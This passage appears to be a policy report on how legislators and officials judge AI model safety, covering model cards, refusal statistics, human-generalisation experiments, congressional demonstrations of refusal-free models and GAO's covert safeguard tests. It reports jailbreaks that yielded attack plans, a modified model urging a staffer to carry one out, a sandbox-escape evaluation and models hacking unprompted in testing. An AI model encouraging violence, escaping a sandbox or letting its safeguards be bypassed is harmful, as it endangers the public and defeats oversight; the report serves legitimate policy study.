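People needed more help deciding what to check. The experts warned that newcomers don't know which questions to ask, and that terms like "precision" and "recall" confuse even students of the subject. One expert thought the model performed well for one group, then noticed how few sentences the result was based on and changed their mind. The working version therefore showed a warning when a group was small. It also offered ready-made sentences about sensitive characteristics, but the analysts mostly preferred their own examples. This is a problem if the model fails worst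 on examples the reader would never think to try. People also make mistakes when they generalise from the examples they do try.

Crisan and colleagues hoped to encourage "productive skepticism", an attitude that is neither too dismissive nor too trusting. A reader with this attitude would want to know how often the model makes an error before rejecting it over one wrong label, and would still look for sentences it might mislabel after seeing ten correct ones. The study suggests that interaction with clear guidance could help people develop this attitude. It did not measure whether the analysts' trust matched the model's accuracy, and two analysts worried that more guidance on safety could create a false sense of security.

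The choice of model also limits how far the study's findings apply to legislators. The analysts could judge the model's answers themselves, because anyone can see that "positive" is the wrong label for an angry complaint, but a legislator who asks a large language model for an exploit usually can't judge the answer. For officials, the study supports rewriting the documents more strongly than adding a box where readers can type their own inputs.

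### Who chooses the tests on developers' pages

Developers also publish their own results online. In May 2025, OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) let readers select from four kinds of tests, including ones for false statements and for resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training). Readers could compare several OpenAI models, but not models from other companies. OpenAI called the results "a subset" of its safety evaluations and referred readers to its system cards for a fuller view.

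In November 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page was mainly a list of system cards and updates to them, which readers open one at a time. The cards are now web pages with change logs that record corrections. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a health benchmark, on 22 September because it had set up the test wrongly.

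OpenAI also decides when to stop publishing a test's results. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) announced that OpenAI would soon stop publishing results from an older set of tests for forbidden content, because its recent models passed nearly all of them. The Astra card drops two tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, for the same reason. Dropping such tests is sensible, because a test that every model passes can't show which model is better. But it could still reveal that a new model had become worse, and outsiders lose that check when OpenAI stops publishing the results.

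The replacements are deliberately harder. OpenAI built some of them from conversations that its existing models had handled badly, so the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use. It also warns that scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, so an official who plotted one score from each card would probably see a false trend. Comparisons with older models within a single card are safer, although OpenAI sometimes tests a later version of an older model than the one it originally released.

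Outside testers may have little say in which of their results are published. *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, includes OpenAI's description of its arrangements in July 2025. The company published excerpts from outside evaluators' reports, either agreed with the evaluators or written for the purpose, and kept "the final say" over what went into its system cards. Evaluators could freely publish results from their own tests after a model's release, but needed approval to publish results from pre-release testing.

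Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) lets readers choose a model and read a plain-language summary of its system card. Anthropic picks the tests, which differ between models. The entry for Claude Sonnet 5.5 covers political even-handedness and honesty, while the one for Claude Haiku 5.5 covers elections and safety when the model acts as an agent. The entry for Claude Opus 5.5 describes conversations about disordered eating and attempts to escape from a computing sandbox.

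The selection includes some unflattering results. For instance, Anthropic reports that when developers use Sonnet 5.5 directly, it acknowledges other political viewpoints slightly less often than its predecessor did. The summaries also explain some methods that a careful reader would want to know about, such as using another Claude model to grade the answers on even-handedness. One chart in the Haiku entry includes models from other companies.

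But the arrangement can hide a relevant result from someone who looks in the obvious place. Anthropic gave several models 61 harmful requests related to cybersecurity, such as requests to write malware, and ran each request ten times. Opus 5.5 refused 81.0% of the time, less often than Haiku 5.5 at 84.3% or Mythos 5.1 at 88.5%. All three figures are in the entry for Haiku 5.5. An official who wanted to know whether Opus 5.5 would help with a cyberattack on a hospital, and selected Opus 5.5 from the menu, would find results about eating disorders instead.

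## Experiments on what people conclude from a few prompts

An official who cannot find the refusal rate for Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's page might try a few harmful requests instead. Anthropic's figure of 81% came from 610 attempts. At that rate, the model would refuse all five of five similar requests about 35% of the time (0.81⁵), and the official might conclude that it always refuses.

Rarer failures are even easier to miss. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 100 tries, someone who tries ten independent prompts has about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of seeing no failure.

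To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, a tester needs a long run of clean trials. It has to be so long that a model with a 1% failure rate would produce it no more than 5% of the time. The number of trials, *n*, must therefore satisfy

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, so the tester needs 299 trials. For any small failure rate *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the tester needs about 3/*p* trials. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials.

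| Trials with no failure | Chance of this result if the true failure rate is 1% | Highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 26% |
| 30 | 74% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 37% | 3.0% |
| 299 | 5% | 1.0% |

At a minute per prompt, 299 trials take five hours, and a single bad answer raises the number of trials needed to 473. Sending the same request 299 times also doesn't test any other wording.

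### What one bad answer proves

A single bad answer refutes the claim that a model never gives one, but it is poor evidence of how often the model does. If one of ten prompts gets a bad answer, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%. Seeing a bad answer also doesn't show that it works or that it helps anyone do more than they could without the model.

A short session therefore supports some claims much better than others. When members of Congress tried models without safeguards on Capitol Hill, a few prompts could be enough to show that the models could give harmful answers, but a few refusals from an ordinary model would have been very little evidence that it reliably refuses. Failed attempts to draw out an ability are also weak evidence that the model lacks it, because the official might have written poor prompts.

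The arithmetic covers repeated draws from one pool of questions. Officials usually want to know how a model would perform on questions they didn't ask, so they must assume something about how its performance on one question relates to its performance on another. Several research teams have measured the assumptions people make.

### From one answer to the next question

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) define the human generalization function as a person's belief that model *f* will answer question *x* correctly after the person has seen its answer to a different question, *x′*. They write it as *b*(*x* | *x′*, *f*). Subtracting the person's earlier belief about *x* from this gives the effect of seeing that answer.

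The respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each respondent read a question and estimated the chance that a language model would get it right. The respondent then saw how a model had answered another question and could revise the estimate. Respondents did this for 15 pairs of questions, which took about 12 minutes, without being told which model had answered. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks and covered subjects ranging from law and chemistry to logic puzzles.

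In a pilot, most random pairs of questions had no effect on people's estimates. The team therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and used mostly those pairs in later rounds. The final collection contains 18,972 judgements, including 492 that each combine the views of at least eight people. Because of this selection, the collection overstates how often people generalise, but it is a good record of how they do it.

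People do this fairly consistently. Given one pair of questions that had changed people's beliefs and one that had not, BERT ranked them correctly 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a simple formula based only on whether the first answer was right. Wrong answers had more influence, with BERT's predicted chance of a change averaging 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. One respondent explained an estimate with "This question is just math, it should know".

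Such habits are harmless if the model's strengths happen to match them. Vafa and colleagues illustrate the danger with two imaginary models. Model A answers every arithmetic question correctly and gets everything else wrong. Model B answers every arithmetic and multivariable calculus question correctly but fails at single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Because B gets right everything that A does, it will never do worse than A on a fixed test.

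Suppose someone has 300 questions, 100 each on arithmetic, calculus and topics of intermediate difficulty, and briefly tries two models. Model A fails at calculus immediately, so they use it only for arithmetic. Model B does well on both arithmetic and calculus, so they assume it can handle everything in between and give it all 300 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on all 300 questions | 33% | 67% |
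| Questions the person hands over | 100 | 300 |
| Right and wrong answers in use | 100 right, 0 wrong | 200 right, 100 wrong |
| Accuracy in use | 100% | 67% |
| Net value if a wrong answer costs as much as a right one is worth | 100 | 100 |
| Net value if a wrong answer costs nine times as much | 100 | −700 |

The accuracy of a model *f* in use is the sum over all questions *x* of *h*(*x* | *f*) × *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*)), where *h* is the share of the work that consists of question *x*, and *t* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A benchmark fixes the mix of questions in advance, but in practice the mix depends on what people believe about the model, so a model that scores higher on the benchmark can be less accurate in use.

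Whether B is really worse depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a wrong answer does *c* times as much harm as a right one does good, using a model is worthwhile only when the chance of a right answer is above *c*/(1 + *c*). If *c* is nine, the threshold is 90%, and medical advice might call for 99%.

Vafa and colleagues then tested eight real models: Alpaca, Mistral Instruct, StripedHyena Nous, three sizes of Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They sampled 500 pairs of questions, put the same questions to every model, and used BERT to estimate what people would have expected. Each model's score, from 0 to 1, measured how well those expectations matched its answers. With right and wrong answers weighted equally, GPT-4 scored highest at 0.569 and Alpaca lowest at 0.466. At the 99% threshold, which weights wrong answers much more heavily, Alpaca scored highest at 0.392 and GPT-4 lowest at 0.379.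 The team concluded that short interactions make people overconfident about the largest models when mistakes have serious consequences.

The evidence for that last step is thin. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong, and roughly equals the average doubt people would have had about its ability to answer them. The scores therefore imply that people would have given GPT-4 a bit more than a 60% chance of answering correctly on questions it got wrong, and Alpaca a point or two less. People were far too confident about every model's mistakes, and the difference between models was tiny. Someone who is 60% confident in a model also shouldn't use it for a task that demands 99% confidence, so the scores don't show that people would have made the costly mistakes.

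A smaller test in the same paper is more persuasive. Respondents saw answers to chemistry questions and logic puzzles without knowing whether a person or a model had written them, then predicted how the same person or model would do on another question. Their confidence predicted people's performance better than it predicted models' performance. Since they didn't know which was which, the most likely explanation is that models make mistakes in less familiar patterns.

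All eight models are long out of date, and the ranking may not hold for current ones. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, later examined the mechanism in theory, using a mathematical model of a worker who divides limited effort among projects done with an AI system. A worker who overrates the system puts too little effort into each project, and over some range a larger system makes overall results worse. For a worker who underrates it, a larger system still improves results, but more slowly. The analysis shows that a better system can make results worse under fairly simple assumptions, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

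### Judging a model by what people find hard

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) propose that these mistakes come from human projection, their term for expecting AI to struggle with whatever people find hard. If a problem has difficulty *d* for people and *a* for the AI system, a person who projects judges its difficulty for the system to be λ*d* + (1 − λ)*a*, where λ runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (considering only human difficulty). The person also assumes the system has one general level of ability, so failure on an easy problem looks like strong evidence of low ability, and success on a hard one looks like strong evidence of high ability.

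That reasoning works for schoolchildren. To see whether it works for AI, Dreyfuss and Raux compared adults and ChatGPT on 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. Adults got 67% right on average and the August 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82%. But ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, including those that nearly every adult could solve.

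The researchers paid 911 people to predict whether ChatGPT would solve various problems. On average, people expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest, which overrated it on the easy ones and underrated it on the hard ones. Participants then learned how ChatGPT had done on one problem and revised a prediction about another. A success raised their confidence more if the problem was hard. The estimates imply an extra rise of about 13 percentage points for a problem that 80% more of the adults had failed. A failure lowered their confidence more if the problem was easy, but difficulty had about half as much influence as it did for successes. An official who sees a model solve a very hard problem may therefore trust it too much with a routine calculation.

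Silly mistakes can also make people reject a useful system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expectant parents real mistakes by a parenting chatbot whose answers were mostly good. The mistakes were all equally useless, but some were more understandable than others. For example, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is a more understandable mistake than advice on baby food. Among parents who saw the more understandable mistakes, 49% chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who saw the less understandable ones. In the first group, 3.3% went on to use the chatbot, compared with 1.3% in the second.

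Given such results, Anthis, Cha and colleagues expected mistakes on easy tasks to put people off more than mistakes on hard ones. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) reports their test of that preregistered prediction on 577 US adults, who watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The researchers made the tool fail on one, three or five of the diagrams, always either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents for each diagram it got right.

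More failures lowered the bids, from an average of 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. But it hardly mattered whether the failed diagrams were easy or hard. The average bids were 23 and 25 cents respectively, a difference that could easily be chance.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Dreyfuss and Raux found their stronger effect after successes, while Anthis and colleagues varied only the failures. Participants who saw failures on easy tasks became more pessimistic about AI on a questionnaire, even though their bids barely changed. In an exploratory analysis, the expected pattern also appeared among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, but only when the tool failed five times. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may tolerate an odd pattern of mistakes if they can see it clearly. Their participants could see it easily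 because they watched the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty and then read a summary.

Participants also bid more cautiously than they would have if they were simply overconfident. When the prize is 50 cents, a tool that succeeds nine times in ten is worth up to 45 cents a try, but people who had seen one failure in ten bid only 27 cents. They had to write the prompts themselves and may have doubted their own skill. Some caution also made sense because ten demonstrations are weak evidence of how often a tool succeeds.

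### Expecting the model to choose as a person would

Officials may also want to know how an AI agent would act for someone when there is no single right answer, such as when it manages their money. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, studied such choices in a January 2025 online experiment. They asked 300 Americans to make nine decisions involving tokens worth real money. The participants then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose, on average, on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of the truth. They were not told that the chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o.

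| Decision | People's own average | People's prediction for the chatbot | GPT-4o's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens out of 100 to give to a stranger | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens out of 100 to bet on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| How often to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other | 57% | 51% | 10% |

In all nine decisions, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Participants also expected the chatbot to share their tastes. If a participant gave away ten more tokens than average, they predicted that the chatbot would give about 3.5 more. The pattern also appeared in a sharing problem participants had not faced themselves, so they weren't just repeating their earlier answers.

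Participants saw none of the chatbot's choices before predicting them. The experiment therefore measured the assumptions people bring to a model. An official would have to unlearn these by using it. The researchers also had GPT-4o answer without reasoning first, and a model that reasons might choose differently. They expect people to keep projecting their own tastes onto AI even if future models choose more like the average person.

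In September 2025, the team asked 300 other people to predict human choices instead. These participants projected their own tastes about as strongly as the first group had, but their predictions were considerably more accurate. Projecting one's own tastes evidently leads to less error when people are predicting what another person will choose.

### Whether practice and feedback help

He and colleagues found that participants who used AI more often did not predict GPT-4o's choices any better. This gives little support to the idea, which supporters of hands-on access could argue, that officials who use a model for weeks will learn its quirks. However, participants reported their own experience, and they had probably never tried to learn to predict a model's choices.

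Feedback helps, but only partly. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked 203 online workers to answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, the workers estimated how many questions either another person or an AI system had got right. Workers who received no feedback expected the AI system to beat them by 3 questions out of 12, and another person to beat them by 0.8.

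The rest learned the true scores after each set. Their estimates improved quickly over the first four to six sets, or 48 to 72 questions, and then changed slowly. After all 16 sets, they still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points above equally accurate people. They were also slow to learn which topics a system was good at, and kept their estimates for each topic too close to the system's overall average. This is a serious limitation for officials, who often need to know about one particular weakness.

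Dreyfuss and Raux gave 117 participants 60 rounds of practice, in which they assigned each mathematics problem to a person or an AI system and saw whether the answer was right. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI system solved 66% of both, so the best plan was to assign easy problems to people and hard ones to the AI. One group saw the AI system presented as human-like and named Morgan, and 34% of them still chose it for every problem at the end. Only 15% did so in the other group, which saw the same system presented as a "black box". In the first group, 55% chose the best plan, compared with 73% in the second.

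The mistake was understandable. Someone who divided the 30 easy problems equally between people and AI would see the AI do at least as well about 30% of the time by luck alone. Using AI for all of the final 20 problems would also produce 13.2 right answers on average, only slightly fewer than the 14.4 under the best plan. But luck affected both groups equally, so it doesn't explain the difference between them. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black-box description also discouraged participants from using AI for everything, but it did not lead more of them to the best plan. A plainer interface may be worth trying in officials' sessions, though the evidence that it improves judgement is still weak.

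Experienced professionals can also misjudge AI tools. Qi and Wang cite a METR experiment in which experienced software developers expected AI tools to make them more than 20% faster. The developers took 19% longer with the tools, and afterwards still believed they had saved time.

People may also test a model very little in ordinary use. *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, from the Finnish research institute HIIT, describes two experiments in which about 500 people answered questions from an American law-school admission test, half of them with AI. Most users rarely sent ChatGPT more than one prompt per question and often just copied the question into it.

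Officials who plan a test in advance, deciding which prompts to send and what counts as a failure, are less likely to stop at a convenient moment or remember only the striking answers. Planning also makes the limits of the evidence clearer. If an official divides 300 prompts equally among three kinds of request and sees no failures, each kind has had only 100 trials, enough to rule out failure rates above 3% but not a rate of 1%. The argument for planning is based on this arithmetic, because none of these experiments tested whether people with a plan reach better conclusions.

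Reading a score requires generalising too. An official who assumes a model can calculate someone's tax bill because it scored 99% on a mathematics benchmark is making much the same inference as one who assumes this after trying three sums. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), which examines the use of language models to simulate people in research, warns that researchers can also generalise this way, expecting a model that resembles people on one task to resemble them on related tasks. It cites a review of 53 studies, only one of which had compared the models' predictions with people's predictions on new scenarios.

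Most of the experiments described here resemble reading a report more than testing a model. The participants in Vafa's survey, the mathematics experiments and the trivia study judged a model from results the researchers gave them, and did not write their own prompts. People could make the same mistakes after reading a few memorable examples in a system card. The experiments are good evidence that people generalise badly from small samples, but they do not show that officials would judge a model better by reading about it than by trying it.

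### No officials among the participants

None of these experiments tested officials or legislative staff. Most participants were members of the public recruited online. The business analysts who tried an interactive model card are a closer match, but that study did not measure whether their trust was warranted.

Officials could do better or worse than the survey volunteers. A hospital regulator can spot a bad answer about patient records that would fool most volunteers, and a legislator used to questioning witnesses may be harder to impress. But legislators often see a model with someone who wants a particular vote and has chosen prompts to help win it. Many of the volunteers also earned more for accurate predictions, which gave them a reason to think carefully that officials may lack.

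A fairly inexpensive experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could randomly assign legislative staff to read a summary of a model's test results, use the model for half an hour, do both, or do neither. All participants would then predict how often the model succeeds on tasks they haven't seen, and the researchers would compare those predictions with the model's actual results.

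## Members of Congress try AI models without safeguards

Without such an experiment, the nearest evidence comes from legislators who have tried AI models at organised events. The best documented are two demonstrations in the US House of Representatives in 2026. Both were run by the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha that the Department of Homeland Security funds. Its staff and students brought laptops running models that had been modified to answer harmful requests instead of refusing them.

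### The sessions in April and September

The House Homeland Security Committee hosted the first session behind closed doors on 22 April. A Politico article from that day, which the committee reprinted as *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026), described it as a briefing for all House lawmakers. In September, NCITE (2026) described it as a session for the committee's 33 members. Politico is probably right about who was invited, since it was reporting at the time and the committee reprinted the article without correcting it. NCITE may have been describing who mostly came, as three of the four members Politico quoted chair the committee or one of its subcommittees. No account gives a head count.

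Two NCITE researchers, Sam Hunter and Joel Elson, led the session. NCITE (2026) reported two days later that students and members of Congress typed in scenarios involving attacks and explosives, and that the models gave detailed answers. The organisers concealed the names of the models, which came from the US and abroad. Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the committee, asked one how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer "in under three seconds". Gabe Evans of Colorado gave the example of asking how to make a nuclear bomb, and said the models "gave answers to all of those things".

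The committee hosted NCITE again on 1 September, at an all-day exhibition marking 25 years since the 9/11 attacks. The exhibition had seven laptop stations in a hearing room, each covering one part of a terrorist's work, such as propaganda or choosing a target. Members, congressional staff and other federal employees went from station to station, where NCITE's researchers and students explained what they were seeing. One of NCITE's photographs shows a student directing Garbarino to enter a prompt.

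At another laptop, three staffers asked for an attack plan and got step-by-step instructions. One of them then asked the model whether to carry out the plan, and the reply was yes. "It's a real wake-up call," said one of the three, who works for a member from Louisiana. Don Bacon, whose Nebraska district includes NCITE's headquarters, visited all seven stations. He had not known that such models existed.

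All the members named in these accounts are Republicans, although the committee called the April session bipartisan. It is therefore hard to tell what Democrats thought of the demonstrations.

### The case for typing the question

Pedro Allende, the Homeland Security under secretary for science and technology, said in September that he thought the exercise was worthwhile because "a piece of paper that tells you what you're doing is one thing", but typing in an attack and seeing the response is "irreplaceable in the eyes of a congressperson".

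The argument for hands-on access is mainly that it holds legislators' attention and convinces them better than a memo does. A memo warning that free AI models will help plan a massacre is one of dozens they receive, and a busy reader may suspect exaggeration. Someone who has asked a model for that help and read its answer has much less reason to doubt the warning. Gina Ligon, NCITE's director, pointed out that the people at the laptops would be the ones making the laws.

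Bacon's surprise supports Allende. A legislator who has only used popular chatbots could easily assume that every model refuses such requests, or that a company is watching for them. The models the members tried run on the user's own computer, so the original developer cannot see the questions or withdraw the service. A law that applied only to the companies behind popular chatbots would not cover them. Learning this can change what a legislator thinks a bill needs to include, so it is worth an afternoon of their time.

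But the evidence that typing works better than reading is all testimonial, and Allende's department funds NCITE.

### What a participant could conclude

The participants saw many detailed answers, so they were right to believe that models without refusals exist and will respond.

The members had less direct evidence of how easy the models are to get, because NCITE had set up the laptops beforehand. NCITE was right that the models are easy to get, but the written evidence for this is better. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WYSU, 2026), a report from NPR, puts the number of such models on the hosting site Hugging Face at over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024. After the April session, Andy Ogles of Tennessee, who chairs the committee's cybersecurity subcommittee, talked about what was available on "the black market". NPR corrected him, since the models are on ordinary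 public websites. The mistake could affect legislation, because a legislator who pictures a black market will think of police work and may never consider rules for hosting sites.

It is unclear whether the answers were accurate, because few members could have judged them and none of the accounts mentions an expert doing so. The speed that impressed Garbarino is not evidence of accuracy, because a model can produce nonsense just as quickly. Hadley (2026) notes in *Guardrails Under Test* that removing refusals can make a model perform measurably worse, so these models may have been less competent than the originals.

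To show uplift, someone would have had to compare the answers with web search results. In April, NCITE gave reporters a comparison of two models instead. Users asked each model to plan an attack on a public celebration in Washington, and the one with safeguards refused while the other gave instructions. This shows only how removing refusals changes the response to one request.

The staffer's last question is different because anyone can see, without knowing chemistry, that the model told a would-be murderer to go ahead. Hunter told NPR that he found this encouragement more worrying than the information itself. That a model can do this may be the most useful thing a non-specialist could learn at one of these laptops, although one reply can't show how often it happens.

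The question also seems to have been the staffer's own idea, making it one of the few clear cases in the room of a participant deciding what to test. NCITE had already chosen the models and the subject of each station. Participants could choose their words, and sometimes their question, but they had little chance to look for evidence against the organisers' case. Someone exploring freely might have asked the model about a subject they knew well and caught it making things up. The organisers also concealed the models' names, probably to avoid advertising them, so nobody could repeat the test afterwards.

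For the same reason, the sessions revealed nothing about the strongest commercial models. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were less than a year behind the best closed ones, according to an international report that NPR cited in May. Hadley describes a July test that measured such a gap, which the sessions could not do with an unnamed model on a laptop. British and American government testers ran Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, through a simulated 32-step cyberattack. It got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems.

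### Tests that graded the answers

Hadley runs Tech Against Terrorism, which has begun to measure what NCITE demonstrated. In a pilot, it graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models. The two models that had lost their safety training complied with 89% and 100% of requests. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) also found that 20 modified models complied with unsafe requests much more often than unmodified ones, which complied with 19.2% on average. Members who left the sessions thinking that these models answer nearly anything were therefore roughly right, though a few prompts were not enough to show it.

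The pilot also compared the answers with what a competent person could find through web searches in a similar time. Across all 27 models, 57% of responses were full refusals and around a third gave real help beyond a search. The remaining responses, about one in ten, were not full refusals but gave no real help beyond a search. The choice of scenario also matters a great deal, since changing only the stated reason for a request raised compliance from 17% to 42%.

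These figures come from a small first run with one reply per prompt. Hadley argues in the same article that developers should have to face more tests of this kind. The article doesn't give a separate uplift figure for the two models without safety training, so the question the NCITE sessions left open is still only partly answered.

In spring 2026, Congress's own investigators at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok with their safeguards in place. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released to the public on 18 November, reports that each platform produced an attack plan in under 12 hours. The safeguards intervened every time, but the investigators got past them. They then checked the plans through research, surveillance and expert interviews, and judged them feasible. None of the information was new, but the platforms had put it together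 within hours "rather than weeks or months".

| Claim | NCITE's sessions | Hadley's pilot | GAO's covert tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models without refusals exist and answer | Shown | Measured on two models | Not tested |
| The answers are accurate | Not tested | Nine of 27 models gave accurate operational instructions at least once | Investigators and experts found the plans feasible |
| The answers add something to a web search | Not tested | Graded against searches | GAO found a large saving of time |
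| Popular commercial products can give such answers | Not tested | Four closed models in the sample | Shown for four platforms |

A member who reads GAO's summary can justifiably conclude much more than one who spent an hour at the laptops, because people checked the results it reports. This complicates Allende's contrast. The summary also has limits. GAO warns that the time needed would vary with the topic and the user's experience, and the summary does not report a second team doing the same job without AI. Readers also can't tell which product produced which plan. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) explains that GAO assigned the platforms to its two scenarios at random and labelled them A to D.

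### Other demonstrations for legislators

The Center for AI Policy, an organisation that campaigned for AI safety laws, brought AI demonstrations to Capitol Hill before NCITE did. On 24 February 2025 it displayed exhibits by research groups from 14 universities in a room in a House office building. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, and many congressional staffers tried tools that imitated voices, misrepresented drone deployments and designed new viruses. The center's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* (2025) describes the purpose as helping to motivate Congress to legislate.

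Visitors could judge some of these exhibits better than others. Anyone can hear whether a fake voice is convincing, but only laboratory work could show whether a virus design on a screen would work.

CivAI, a non-profit founded by two software engineers, tailors its demonstrations to the people watching them. For an event for California legislative staff in May 2025, Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal let it copy his voice and image. He told Pluribus News, in *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*, that the copies were "strikingly accurate". He was well placed to judge their accuracy, but it is less certain that they would have fooled a voter who had heard him speak twice. Lowenthal also concluded that regulation was far behind the technology. That might be true, but to know, he would have needed to compare the demonstration with existing law.

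CivAI's founders do not pitch particular policies, which removes one reason to distrust them. They say they want legislators to act on the present state of the technology rather than an old impression of it. But they still choose what to show, and they told Pluribus News that they were "quite concerned about negative outcomes". A newer CivAI demonstration deals with biological attacks, and most of the audience will be no more able to judge what they are shown than the members who asked about nuclear bombs.

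### Briefings by the companies

On 23 April 2026, the day after NCITE's first session, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave the Homeland Security Committee's staff a classified briefing about their new models for cybersecurity work. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* does not mention staff using the models.

The briefings had a clear advantage over NCITE's laptops because they covered the strongest models. Anthropic had not released Mythos Preview to the public, so committee staff could not have tried it on their own. Staff could also question the people who built the models. But the staff depended on the companies to choose which facts to present, much as readers of a system card do, and because the briefings were classified, outsiders could not point out omissions.

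In May, Anthropic gave committee members a live demonstration of Mythos. The House Homeland Security Committee's *We Need to Be Able to Defend At Computer Speed* (2026) records Garbarino saying that Anthropic told the model to find a vulnerability in a bank and empty the accounts, and that the model did so, then fixed the flaw. The bank was presumably a mock-up, though Garbarino did not say. What the demonstration implies for real banks depends heavily on how well this bank was defended, which a spectator could hardly have judged.

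Garbarino concluded that defenders urgently need access to models like Mythos, and that anyone who watched would understand why. That view is reasonable, but it is also convenient for a company that supplies such models. Pfluger had called for guardrails after NCITE's session on models without safeguards. Each demonstration gave members real information about a different danger, and the remedy members favored matched what the presenters had chosen to show.

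Press reports soon confused the two events. Raw Story's *GOP rep terrified after ‘closed-door demo’ of new tech* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's demonstration had included a plan for kidnapping a lawmaker, produced in 30 seconds. The passage it quoted from the newsletter Punchbowl News attributed the plan to "one unspecified model". In April, Politico had reported that Garbarino asked the kidnapping question at the NCITE session and got an answer in under three seconds. The two reports almost certainly describe the same incident, which Raw Story wrongly linked to Anthropic. A public log of models, prompts and answers, with the dangerous parts blacked out, would have made the mistake easy to catch.

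### Bills, letters and hearings since

Members told Axios that the April session had given them new urgency about regulating AI. This is the most direct evidence that the session had an effect, and it concerns how members felt. Some were already worried. Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a House roundtable, held six days before the session, where members took turns sharing their fears about AI.

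Pfluger was also working on AI and terrorism before the demonstration. According to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Subcommittee Chairman Pfluger Requests GAO Review of Threats Posed by AI-Enabled Terrorism* (2026), the House passed his bill in November 2025 to require annual assessments of the threat. The Senate had not voted on the bill when MeriTalk's *Rep. Pfluger Warns of AI Threat, Seeks GAO Probe* covered his March request to GAO. That request may have led to GAO's covert tests, but it can't have been a response to the demonstration, which took place a month later.

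Later events had other stated causes. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a bill for a federal AI framework the week after NCITE's visit, but only the timing connects the two, and drafting probably began before the visit. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) ties July's proposal to let the government shut down risky models to a cyber incident involving OpenAI. In September, three House Democrats demanded information from the chief executives of five technology companies about AI agents committing cyberattacks (Office of Rep. Lieu, *In the News*). *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) traces the Democrats' plans in December to hacks that models had carried out on their own during testing.

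According to the public record, real incidents have prompted bills and letters, while the demonstrations appear mainly in the committee's own accounts of its work. The only formal step NCITE attributes to its April session is an invitation to return for another in September.

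## Regulatory sandboxes in finance, medicine and the EU

In the AI sandboxes of Britain's financial and medicines regulators, firms operate the products and run the tests, while officials mostly discuss the plans and read the results. A sandbox can keep a regulator and a firm working on one product for months, compared with the hour or so that a legislator perhaps gets with a model at a demonstration, but the extra time does not necessarily give officials more hands-on access.

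| Programme | Who runs the product | Who designs the tests | What the regulator has at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercharged Sandbox (UK finance) | The firm, on a supplier's platform | The firm | Its own observations of early experiments |
| AI Live Testing (UK finance) | The firm, in real market conditions | The firm, with help from the regulator and a technical partner | The firm's results and the regulator's own observations |
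| AI Airlock (UK medicine) | The firm | The firm and the regulator together | The firm's case study, workshop reports and an analysis of gaps in the rules |
| Article 57 sandboxes (EU) | The firm, under a national authority's supervision | The firm and the authority, in an agreed plan | An exit report that the authority writes |

### Two programmes for financial firms

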